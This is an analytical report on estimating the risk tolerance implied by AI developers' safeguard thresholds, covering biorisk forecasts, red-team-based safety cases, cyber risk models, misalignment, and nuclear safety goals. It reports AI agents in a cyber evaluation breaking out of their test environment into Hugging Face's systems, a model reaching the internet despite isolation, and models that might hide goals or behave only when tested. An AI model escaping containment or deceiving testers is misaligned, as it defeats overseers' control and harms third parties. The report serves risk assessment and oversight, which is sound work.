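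Evidence on harm per success includes a long record of natural pandemics. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, rates this evidence as high, but his range for the deaths in a deliberate epidemic still runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He rates the evidence as low on how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would want to, and how often a released virus would spread widely.

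Of these, the number of people who would want to start an epidemic is probably the hardest to estimate more accurately. More trials can narrow the estimate of laboratory success, but testing a model can't show how many people want to start an epidemic. The estimated risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so if there are really ten a year and the reviewer assumed one, the true risk is ten times the estimate.

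### A forecast of epidemic risk

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the result directly instead of estimating each term. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then how that likelihood would change if AI had certain abilities, and again if certain protections were in place.

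The median expert estimated the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with protections added.

The study's 0.4% forecast with protections is for the influenza scenario, so the figure to compare it with is that scenario's 1.25%, not the 1.5% that appears near it in the abstract. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk without protections and 0.1 points with them, so about a tenth of the added risk remains. The epidemics in question kill more than 100,000 people, so 0.1 points comes to at least 100 expected deaths a year, compared with at least 950 without protections.

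The institute's question included three protections:

- a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models private
- measures to stop people getting round the models' refusals
- laws in major economies making companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders

The remaining tenth of the risk is what would be left if the whole industry and several governments acted. A developer can keep its own weights private and strengthen its own refusals, but it can't make its rivals do the same or pass a law on DNA orders. A company that quoted the tenth as the effect of its own safeguards would therefore overstate what they achieve. The 0.1 points is also the risk added by AI in general, so any one developer's share would be smaller.

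The 0.1-point estimate may be too low because screening DNA orders also hinders attackers who never use AI. If screening alone would lower the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would be adding 0.2 points of risk with screening in place. The published medians don't separate the effects of the protections, so they don't show how far screening alone would lower the baseline.

Rounding could make the true difference larger or smaller than 0.1 percentage points. If 0.3% means between 0.25% and 0.35%, and 0.4% means between 0.35% and 0.45%, the difference is between 0 and 0.2 points. The median expert on one question may also not be the median expert on the other, so the gap between the two medians isn't necessarily the gap a typical expert had in mind. A reviewer could reasonably write "about 0.1 points, perhaps 0 to 0.2", provided they also state the assumptions about industry and governments.

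### How far the forecasters disagreed

Estimates vary widely around the medians. In the institute's follow-up, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their question covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage even if fewer people died. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. Even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

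This affects the expected number of deaths, which depends more on the average forecast than on the median. The average of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% is about 0.44%, almost 1.5 times the median of 0.3%. A few high forecasts can raise the average a lot, while very low ones can barely reduce it. A reviewer should say whether a calculation uses the average or the median.

The researchers surveyed the forecasters again after showing them the results of Active Site's trial. Most had expected AI to help the novices much more than it did, and their median forecast of an outbreak fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the people with AI and only 5% of those without it completed the tasks, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where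 half of non-experts could make influenza.

Each 10-point rise in novices' success rate, between 5% and 50%, raised the forecast by roughly 0.2 points. This helps a company connect what it can measure in a trial with the risk it is trying to limit.

The virology test is a less reliable link. Most of the first panel expected AI to match the best virologists on it only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The first panel's forecasts implied a yearly risk of about 1.5% by then without new protections, but the second panel gave 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second may have allowed for safeguards that developers had already added. A high score on a written test may also change what people can do in a laboratory less than the first panel assumed. For this reason, the influenza scenario, which describes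 what people can make, is a better basis for estimating the risk at a rung.

### Building the estimate from its parts

Righetti breaks the same threat into pieces, and his method makes it easier to see which assumption matters. He considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six quantities:

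1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would get past obstacles such as screening of DNA orders and the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

His AI scenario has two conditions. In a three-month trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus would have to be 10 percentage points higher with AI help. Expert judges would also have to rate attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory.

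About 20 million people worldwide have such a degree and enough money. Righetti estimates that 1% of them could make a virus, that a third of that group would get past the practical obstacles, that 3 in 100 million would try in a given year, and that a fifth of releases would become epidemics. Together, these give about a 0.04% chance of an epidemic each year. In the AI scenario, 11% could make a virus and 6 in 100 million would try, which raises the chance 22-fold, to about 0.9%.

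Righetti does the same for biologists with laboratory doctorates and for people without science degrees. In the baseline, most of the risk comes from the biologists, although there are only about 150,000 of them. With AI, most of it comes from the graduates. The total rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and the expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the probability with capable AI is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals his central estimate without it.

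Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own inputs. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

Righetti's inputs also show that the four-term calculation can understate the added risk if it leaves out the extra attempts AI encourages. Across the three groups, the inputs imply between two and three attempts a year without AI and about five with it. Each attempt's chance of causing an epidemic rises from roughly 0.07% to 0.26%. If a reviewer changes only the chance of success, the added risk is about 0.5 percentage points. If the number of attempts rises as well, it is about 1.2 points. Both results come from multiplying Righetti's central inputs directly. His published totals are somewhat lower, probably because he simulated a range for each input. When a model might encourage people who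 would otherwise not have tried, it is safer to subtract the full risk without the model from the full risk with it.

| Estimate | Event | AI ability in the scenario | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
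| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Outbreak caused by people, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices with AI complete laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 10 points more graduates can make influenza virus; satisfactory attack plans | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Same | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

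The estimates agree more closely than one would expect from their inputs, but they aren't independent. Righetti took several of his inputs from the institute's survey of the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, so if that panel was wrong about how many people would try, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The estimates also cover different risks. Righetti leaves out accidents, states and larger groups, and says his figure is better seen as a lower limit for the biological risk from such AI.

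His headline figures also assume no new protections, so they describe inherent risk. If the institute's factor of one-tenth applied to them, the 0.85 points that AI adds would fall to about 0.09. That is close to the institute's 0.1, though much of the agreement comes from using the institute's own factor.

The two sources differ more on deaths. The figure of at least 100 deaths a year is based on every epidemic killing 100,000 people, the minimum for an epidemic to count. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths. At that severity, a remaining risk of 0.1 percentage points would mean 2,500 expected deaths a year, 25 times as many.

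Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition sets how bad a harm must be to count, while Righetti's figure is an average over many years, in most of which nothing happens. His figure shows that the risk is serious by OpenAI's own measure of harm, but not whether OpenAI would accept it.

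### Measuring what the safeguards take away

In the forecasts, the effect of safeguards is a matter of opinion. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could measure much of it by asking how much more time an attacker needs because of the safeguards. Their example is a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices make dangerous pathogens.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the work an attacker would need help with. It then pays a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get answers to those requests from the guarded assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as an unguarded assistant's answer). It then plots a curve for each team member showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of effort. A separate test measures how much time an attacker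 would lose when the developer bans an account, since constant bans would make the main test slow and erratic.

A formula then turns time into risk:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the added risk. (In the paper, the formula for a world with no assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded one, which looks like a misprint.)

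Safeguards change the success curve by adding to the time an attack takes. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests and can make 10 a day with an unguarded assistant, so the work takes 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. Some people will give up before then, though the attack is still possible.

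How many would-be attackers give up depends on their patience, which Righetti has estimated from how long past bomb and biological plots took to plan and from the views of the institute's panel. As a rough check, he compared the results with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Of those willing to put in a month of effort, he estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years, so the number who persist roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

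His estimate and the method of Clymer and colleagues together give a rule of thumb. Suppose an attack with an unguarded model takes two months and succeeds only if the attacker finishes. Safeguards that add two weeks would lower the risk by about a fifth. To leave only a tenth of the risk, as in the institute's forecast, safeguards would have to stretch the same work to about 20 months. The rule ignores attackers who stop using the model and continue by other means, and those who switch to a rival's model. When attackers switch to a rival's model, the safeguards lower the risk from one company's product but not the total.

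Clymer and colleagues never choose a number for acceptable risk. They call the limit *T* and leave the developer to set it, which would first require translating levels such as "high" into numbers. They do suggest that safeguards should bring risk down to a level comparable to that of an unguarded model at some lower rung. That gives a reviewer another way to find an implied tolerance. If a company releases models at the rung below with no special protections, it has already accepted the inherent risk of those models.

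Their developer also keeps testing after release. If the estimate is heading above *T*, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a sudden failure, in which someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely. In their example the risk took three months to pass *T*, because attackers still needed time to do the work, so a one-month response was quick enough. It would be too slow for an attack that a model could help someone finish in a few days.

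The authors describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it does not estimate the risk from any real product. They handle the uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, although they warn that too much caution raises false alarms and burdens companies without reason. Caution compounds when terms are multiplied, so doubling each of four terms to be safe makes the result 16 times higher. It is usually clearer to use the best estimate of each term, show the range of results, and apply the safety margin once at the end.

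### Cyberattacks

Many cyberattacks take less time than making a biological virus, and some need only a little help from a model, so a method that relies on wearing attackers down is poorly suited to them. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can lead to significant harm. SaferAI took a different approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

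The researchers start with a set of attack scenarios and estimate the risk from each without AI, dividing each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. They then estimate how AI at a given level of ability changes the inputs. They measure ability with benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses security flaws in real software.

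The estimates come from a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers automate a similar process by using language models in place of the experts. They then link the steps in a Bayesian network, which connects probabilities that depend on one another, and sample from it to get a range of results. They report the proportional increase in expected harm and the tactics where AI helps most.

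Dividing an attack into steps matters because small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time, two and a half times as often. The overall gain is smaller if AI can't help with one of the steps, and an average score across many hacking tasks wouldn't show that.

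The estimate is useful for a safeguard ladder mainly because it depends on the benchmark score, so a company could work out the risk at the score where a rung begins before it has a model that scores that high. The link between score and risk breaks down once models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, because the score then has little room to rise as the models improve.

A proportional increase also has to be combined with a baseline to show how much risk is being tolerated. If AI raises expected losses by half, it adds $500 million a year to a type of attack that costs $1 billion a year, but $10 billion to one that costs $20 billion. The baseline is easier to estimate for common cyberattacks such as fraud and ransomware, which happen often enough to count. An attack that shuts down a country's power grid is too rare for that, so its baseline is as uncertain as the one for epidemics.

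Using language models as experts makes it easy to update the estimates whenever a new model appears. But the models may share the same mistakes, in which case asking ten of them adds little to asking one. A developer that used its own model would also be relying on the system whose danger it was trying to measure. Comparing the models' estimates with the human panel's is a sensible check, but only for questions that people have also answered.

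### Models that act against their operators

Anthropic's ladder also has a rung for misaligned AI, and the multiplication works much less well there. In the misuse calculation, many people make separate attempts, which Clymer and colleagues assume are independent. Copies of a model aren't independent, because they share the same weights. If one copy would sabotage its operator in some situation, the others probably would too. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether the model has such a tendency, rather than how often sabotage happens.

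A year without a disaster among a thousand unconnected people would be good evidence that each had only a small chance of causing one. The same record from a thousand copies of one model is weaker evidence, because the copies may all behave safely until the same rare opportunity arises.

Testing for misalignment is also harder than testing for misuse. A red team can imitate a malicious novice quite well, but a model that pursued hidden goals might recognise a test and behave. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has to include a claim that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. They can defend this claim for misuse by arguing that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices make pathogens, but for misalignment the claim assumes much of what the developer is trying to prove.

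A reviewer can still write the risk as the chance that the model has harmful goals, times the chance that it acts on them during the period, times the chance that monitoring fails to stop it, times the harm. There are no past plots from which to estimate the first two chances, and the third depends on what the model can do secretly.

Anthropic's August Risk Report gives a verbal likelihood instead of a number for each step, such as hidden misalignment or a failure to contain it. This is more useful than a single verdict of "low", because a critic can accept one judgement and reject another. The report's main gap is that it doesn't state the period these likelihoods cover.

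The two kinds of risk also change differently over time. The chance of at least one successful attack by outsiders grows with every year a model stays on sale. The chance that a model has hidden goals stays the same, since it either has them or doesn't, though it gets more opportunities to act on them. The company takes that chance again with each new model. If it releases four models in a year and each has a 1% chance of hidden goals, the chance that at least one has them is about 4% if the chances are independent, but as low as 1% if similar training gives hidden goals to all four or to none.

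## Adding the risk that builds up between rungs

The estimates so far describe one model behind one set of safeguards, but a rung's safeguards apply to every model that reaches its threshold and falls short of the next. Accepting a rung therefore means accepting, in advance, the risk from a model just below the next threshold. That is the most dangerous model the rung allows, so the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the rung's implied tolerance.

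### Risk at the bottom and the top of a rung

There is little evidence on how fast risk rises between thresholds, so this calculation assumes, for illustration, that risk grows tenfold from one threshold to the next at a steady rate, while the safeguards stop the same share of misuse throughout.

Suppose the remaining risk is 0.01% a year when a model first reaches the rung. Halfway to the next threshold it is 0.032%, and just below the threshold it is 0.1%. The average over the interval is (10 − 1) ÷ ln 10, or about 3.9, times the starting level. An estimate for the first model on the rung would therefore be about a quarter of the average risk and a tenth of the peak.

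If the interval between rungs lasts a year, the average risk over it is the chance of a disaster during that year. The peak better reflects how much risk the framework accepts, because the developer may still go ahead at that level. If progress stalled just below the next threshold, the framework would allow the developer to run the peak risk every year without adding any protection.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows the risk as a multiple of its starting level for a 12-month interval.

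| Growth across the interval | Average | Just below the next threshold | Three months past the threshold, with the old safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 10 | 17.8 |
| 100 times | 21.5 | 100 | 316 |

Tenfold growth is plausible for biological weapons. A rule of thumb from Parry and colleagues' survey is that yearly risk rises by about 0.2 percentage points for each 10-point rise in novices' success. By that rule, a model that lifts success from 5% to 10% adds 0.1 points of yearly risk, and one that lifts it from 5% to 50% adds 0.9 points, nine times as much.

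To apply the same rule, a reviewer must decide which model an estimate describes. The earlier figure of 0.1 points with protections is based on the assumption that half of non-experts could make influenza virus. A model that capable is probably much nearer the top of a rung than the bottom, so multiplying the figure by ten would count most of the growth twice.

Models are also released at intervals. If a new one came out every three months, the first four in the tenfold example would carry 1, 1.8, 3.2 and 5.6 times the starting risk, and the fifth would reach the next threshold. The public would therefore face at most 5.6 times the starting risk on this rung, although the rung would allow 10 times.

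When the next rung begins, its safeguards must cut the remaining risk by the same factor it grew by, or each rung will start at a higher risk than the last. After tenfold growth, safeguards that stop 90% of misuse must be replaced by ones that stop 99%. If the new ones stop only 98%, the next rung starts at twice the old starting risk and, after another tenfold rise, ends at 20 times that starting risk.

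### Noticing the next threshold late

If thresholds are 12 months apart and risk grows tenfold between them, a developer that notices the next threshold three months late lets risk reach 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times the planned peak. If the thresholds are six months apart, the same delay lets risk reach about 3.2 times the planned peak.

The testing schedule can cause delay. According to a November 2025 comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's rule at the time called for full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. In the tenfold example, risk could more than triple in six months if the compute increase didn't trigger testing sooner.

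Tests can also understate what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound", because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. Delays from different causes add up, so their effects on risk multiply. If a test misses an ability worth three months of progress, and the developer takes three months to test again, the model is six months past the threshold and the risk is 3.2 times the planned peak.

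Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show how far past a threshold the model has gone. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that earlier exposure to the material had inflated the score, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

### Adding up domains, developers and releases

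A model can be on several rungs at once, because each domain of harm has its own thresholds, and OpenAI tracks three domains. A model might have just reached the rung in one domain, be halfway up in another and be near the top in the third. If the starting risks are equal, the total is 1 + 3.2 + 10, or about 14 times the starting risk in one domain, compared with 3 times if a reviewer counted only the risk at the three entry points.

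Simply adding the risks together may still give too low a total, because an ability in one domain can weaken the safeguards in another. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

How to add up risk across developers depends on the kind of risk. If five developers are spread evenly between the bottom and the top of the same rung, their risks add up to almost 22 times the risk at the bottom. That total suits misaligned AI, where each company's models are a separate source of danger. For misuse it is probably too high, because the same few would-be attackers could use any of the five models and most would need only one. The total would then be between 10 times the risk at the bottom, which is the risk from the most dangerous model alone, and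 22 times. Choosing a tolerance includes deciding how to divide one limit among several companies.

Abilities can also pass from one developer's model to another's. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on a frontier model's outputs without permission, and the second model can gain the abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports internal tests in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for such training. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement doesn't affect material that attackers had already copied.

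Marginal standards let risk build up even if every developer complies. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.3% and each new release may raise the current risk by 10%. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as high, at 0.78%. Five developers each releasing two models a year would reach that level in one year. If every release had to keep the total within 10% of the original 0.3%, the risk could never exceed 0.33%.

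Some releases add no risk, and some reduce it by helping defenders, so total risk may rise more slowly in practice. But a standard that compares each model only with the current baseline would not stop it from rising. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk as well gives readers a way to notice the increase.

### The cyber rung in 2026

OpenAI's ladder for cyberattacks gives a real interval to compare with the example. Most of the dates in the table come from the company's own posts, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced the first doubts about Astra. The May and June entries come from press reports on OpenAI's technical account of the Hugging Face incident.

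| Date in 2026 | What happened | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks | Refusals, filters and monitoring for misuse, which OpenAI strengthened at each later launch |
| Late May | An internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | Staff let the evaluation continue |
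| July | Agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems | Reduced safeguards; afterwards OpenAI paused some work and tightened isolation |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra | Stricter isolation, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools; OpenAI paused activities that fell short |
| 18 August | OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training | The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
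| 1 September | OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Stronger refusals, monitoring that can stop a task, and limited access to advanced cyber abilities |
| 5 November | OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical | Access for a small group of vetted customers |

The High rung lasted about six months if it ended when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, and about seven if it ended with the formal declaration. The interval was shorter if OpenAI treated the February model as High before it qualified. The High rung has lasted longer in biology. OpenAI prepared for High there in June 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison lists GPT-5 at that level, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical before Astra. A reviewer should therefore estimate each domain's interval separately.

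Doubling times can also be used to estimate the interval between two thresholds, if the number of doublings between them is known. With a doubling time of four months, thresholds two doublings apart would be eight months apart. OpenAI defines High and Critical in words rather than on a measured scale, so the dates when models crossed them are better evidence. Doubling times also usually describe a capability, such as the length of task a model can finish, and risk may rise faster or more slowly.

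The growth assumption is easier to check as a doubling time. Tenfold growth in a year means risk doubles every 3.6 months. Tenfold growth over the six months of the cyber rung means it doubles every 1.8 months, which is very fast. If risk doubled every four months instead, it would grow 2.8 times over six months and 3.4 times over seven. The tenfold figure may therefore be too high for this rung, and a reviewer who uses it should show the lower figure beside it.

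The growth rate of inherent risk determines whether OpenAI's new safeguards were enough to keep the remaining risk from rising. In OpenAI's tests on a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at High, refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If inherent risk grew 3.4-fold over the rung, the remaining risk would be about 30% lower with Astra than when the rung began. If inherent risk grew tenfold, the remaining risk would be about twice as high.

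The calculation includes only refusals, but OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's most advanced abilities, so the true reduction is probably larger. It also assumes that models refused about as often in February as Sol did later. OpenAI doesn't publish a combined figure for all its protections, so an outsider can't tell whether risk rose or fell from rung to rung.

By OpenAI's account, the public never had access to a Critical model with only High safeguards. It is less clear that the step between "cannot rule out" and a formal rating worked. OpenAI paused part of the work in August and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, then declared the threshold crossed in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient. Because the formal finding came last, the framework's promise to halt development at Critical had little practical effect.

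### Risk during testing

The July incident happened before any release decision. Several OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity evaluation as agents, able to act on their own through software tools. Some broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that an internal research model drove most of the activity and that OpenAI never meant to release it.

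A ladder that counts only released models would leave that model out. For a model rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Neither requirement clearly covers a research model in an evaluation.

OpenAI's evaluators also remove protections on purpose. They use versions of a model that almost never refuse, to find out what an attacker could extract, and the remaining risk then depends mainly on how well the company contains the test. If release safeguards stop 90% of harmful actions, an hour of unguarded testing carries ten times the risk of an hour of guarded use, so testing could add as much risk as release in a tenth of the hours.

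OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the safeguards were strong enough, and the fault was that they didn't apply at that stage. OpenAI also rebuilt some of the evaluation's hardest tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result for Astra is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

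The incident also shows how long a warning can go without a response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates the first sign to late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into the June alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI wasn't running its fuller monitoring of model behaviour on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist as reported by Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do. A six-week delay on a six-month interval has the same effect as a three-month delay on a 12-month interval, a factor of 1.8.

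OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If the staff on call can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

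A second failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet despite its network isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This speeds up a shutdown once someone orders it, but in June the evaluation continued because staff decided not to stop it.

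A reviewer can add testing as a separate line in the estimate. If a serious containment failure happens twice a year and one in 1,000 such failures leads to severe harm, testing adds 0.2% a year, twice the peak in the first example of this section. It is easier to learn how often failures happen than how often they lead to severe harm. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. Even so, a complete record of near misses would make the estimated failure rate much more reliable.

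Rules on testing are moving the same way. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to apply safeguards "along the entire model lifecycle", although The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

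### How much early safeguards help

The calculation assumes that developers wait until a model crosses a threshold before acting, and they often don't. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it tightened controls on Astra 25 days before rating it Critical. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its real ones to keep a safety buffer. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the real one, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its protections.

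A buffer mostly makes up for late detection. In the tenfold example, an alert three months before the threshold cancels a three-month delay and lowers the peak from almost 18 times the starting level to 10 times. If the developer notices the alert at once and immediately applies the next rung's safeguards, the peak is 5.6 times the starting level. If it responds only by testing more often, the peak stays at 10 times. In Astra's case, risk would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 over the 25 days, even if it was growing tenfold in six months.

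Buffers do much less to limit the growth in risk within a rung. To hold the peak to twice the starting level, the developer would have to apply the next rung's safeguards less than four months into a 12-month interval, which in effect adds another rung. Adding a threshold halfway, with safeguards that cut the risk back to its starting level, would lower the peak from 10 times that level to 3.2 times.

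Strengthening safeguards at every release can close the whole gap. With four releases across the interval, each would have to let through about 44% less misuse than the one before to keep the remaining risk constant. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, so its practice may well have been safer than its rung required. But in its framework, OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond the existing ones. A reviewer should report both the peak risk that the written rule allows and the lower figure that the developer's record supports.

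Neither early action nor a buffer before the next threshold helps at the top of a ladder, where there is no next threshold. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. Astra reached Critical in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a model built to find and exploit security flaws did so two months later. The same day, OpenAI widened access to the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved customers of its restricted security programme. Until OpenAI adopts a higher threshold, perhaps one of those it proposed for the whole industry in November, its Critical rung covers every later model, however capable, so the risk the rung implies has no upper limit.

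## How nuclear regulators set numerical safety goals and used them

For years, US regulators licensed reactors without stating how much risk they accepted, as AI developers' ladders leave it unstated now. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Staff listed the accidents that might happen at a plant, assumed pessimistic conditions, and checked that the design could cope. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, nobody quantified the risk that the regulator was implicitly accepting. In 1986, after seven years of argument, the NRC replaced this implied tolerance with published numbers.

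### The first estimates of reactor risk

The regulator could hardly set a numerical goal before anyone could estimate a reactor's risk. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 provided the first method for estimating this risk in the light-water reactors that US utilities use, which are cooled with ordinary water. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe. Analysts trace how equipment and operators could then fail, estimate how often each sequence of failures would occur, and add up the frequencies of those that end badly.

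Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and that the emergency cooling fails 1 in 100 times when operators need it. That sequence damages the reactor's core once in 100,000 years. Ten sequences of the same frequency would together damage the core once in 10,000 years. A full assessment also estimates how often radioactive material would escape the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and how many people would then die.

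Officials had suggested numerical limits before they could do such calculations properly. In 1973, regulatory staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years per reactor, and defined "serious" as exposing someone to more than the radiation dose used in choosing reactor sites. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the regulator, proposed the same frequency but defined a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. This limit was much looser because it applied only to accidents that bad.

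In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that the estimates were uncertain and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement, but thought numbers would give them a standard to judge against. The president's commission on the accident told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better, and the agency promised an explicit policy.

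### The proposals that competed

The advisory committee produced a trial set of goals in 1980. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal that plants should aim for. It based the limits for society as a whole on coal, nuclear power's main competitor. The committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. It proposed that nuclear accidents should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two.

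The committee also wanted to count a large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. It gave early deaths a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths (1,000^1.2). This addresses Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence, but someone has to decide how much worse a large accident is.

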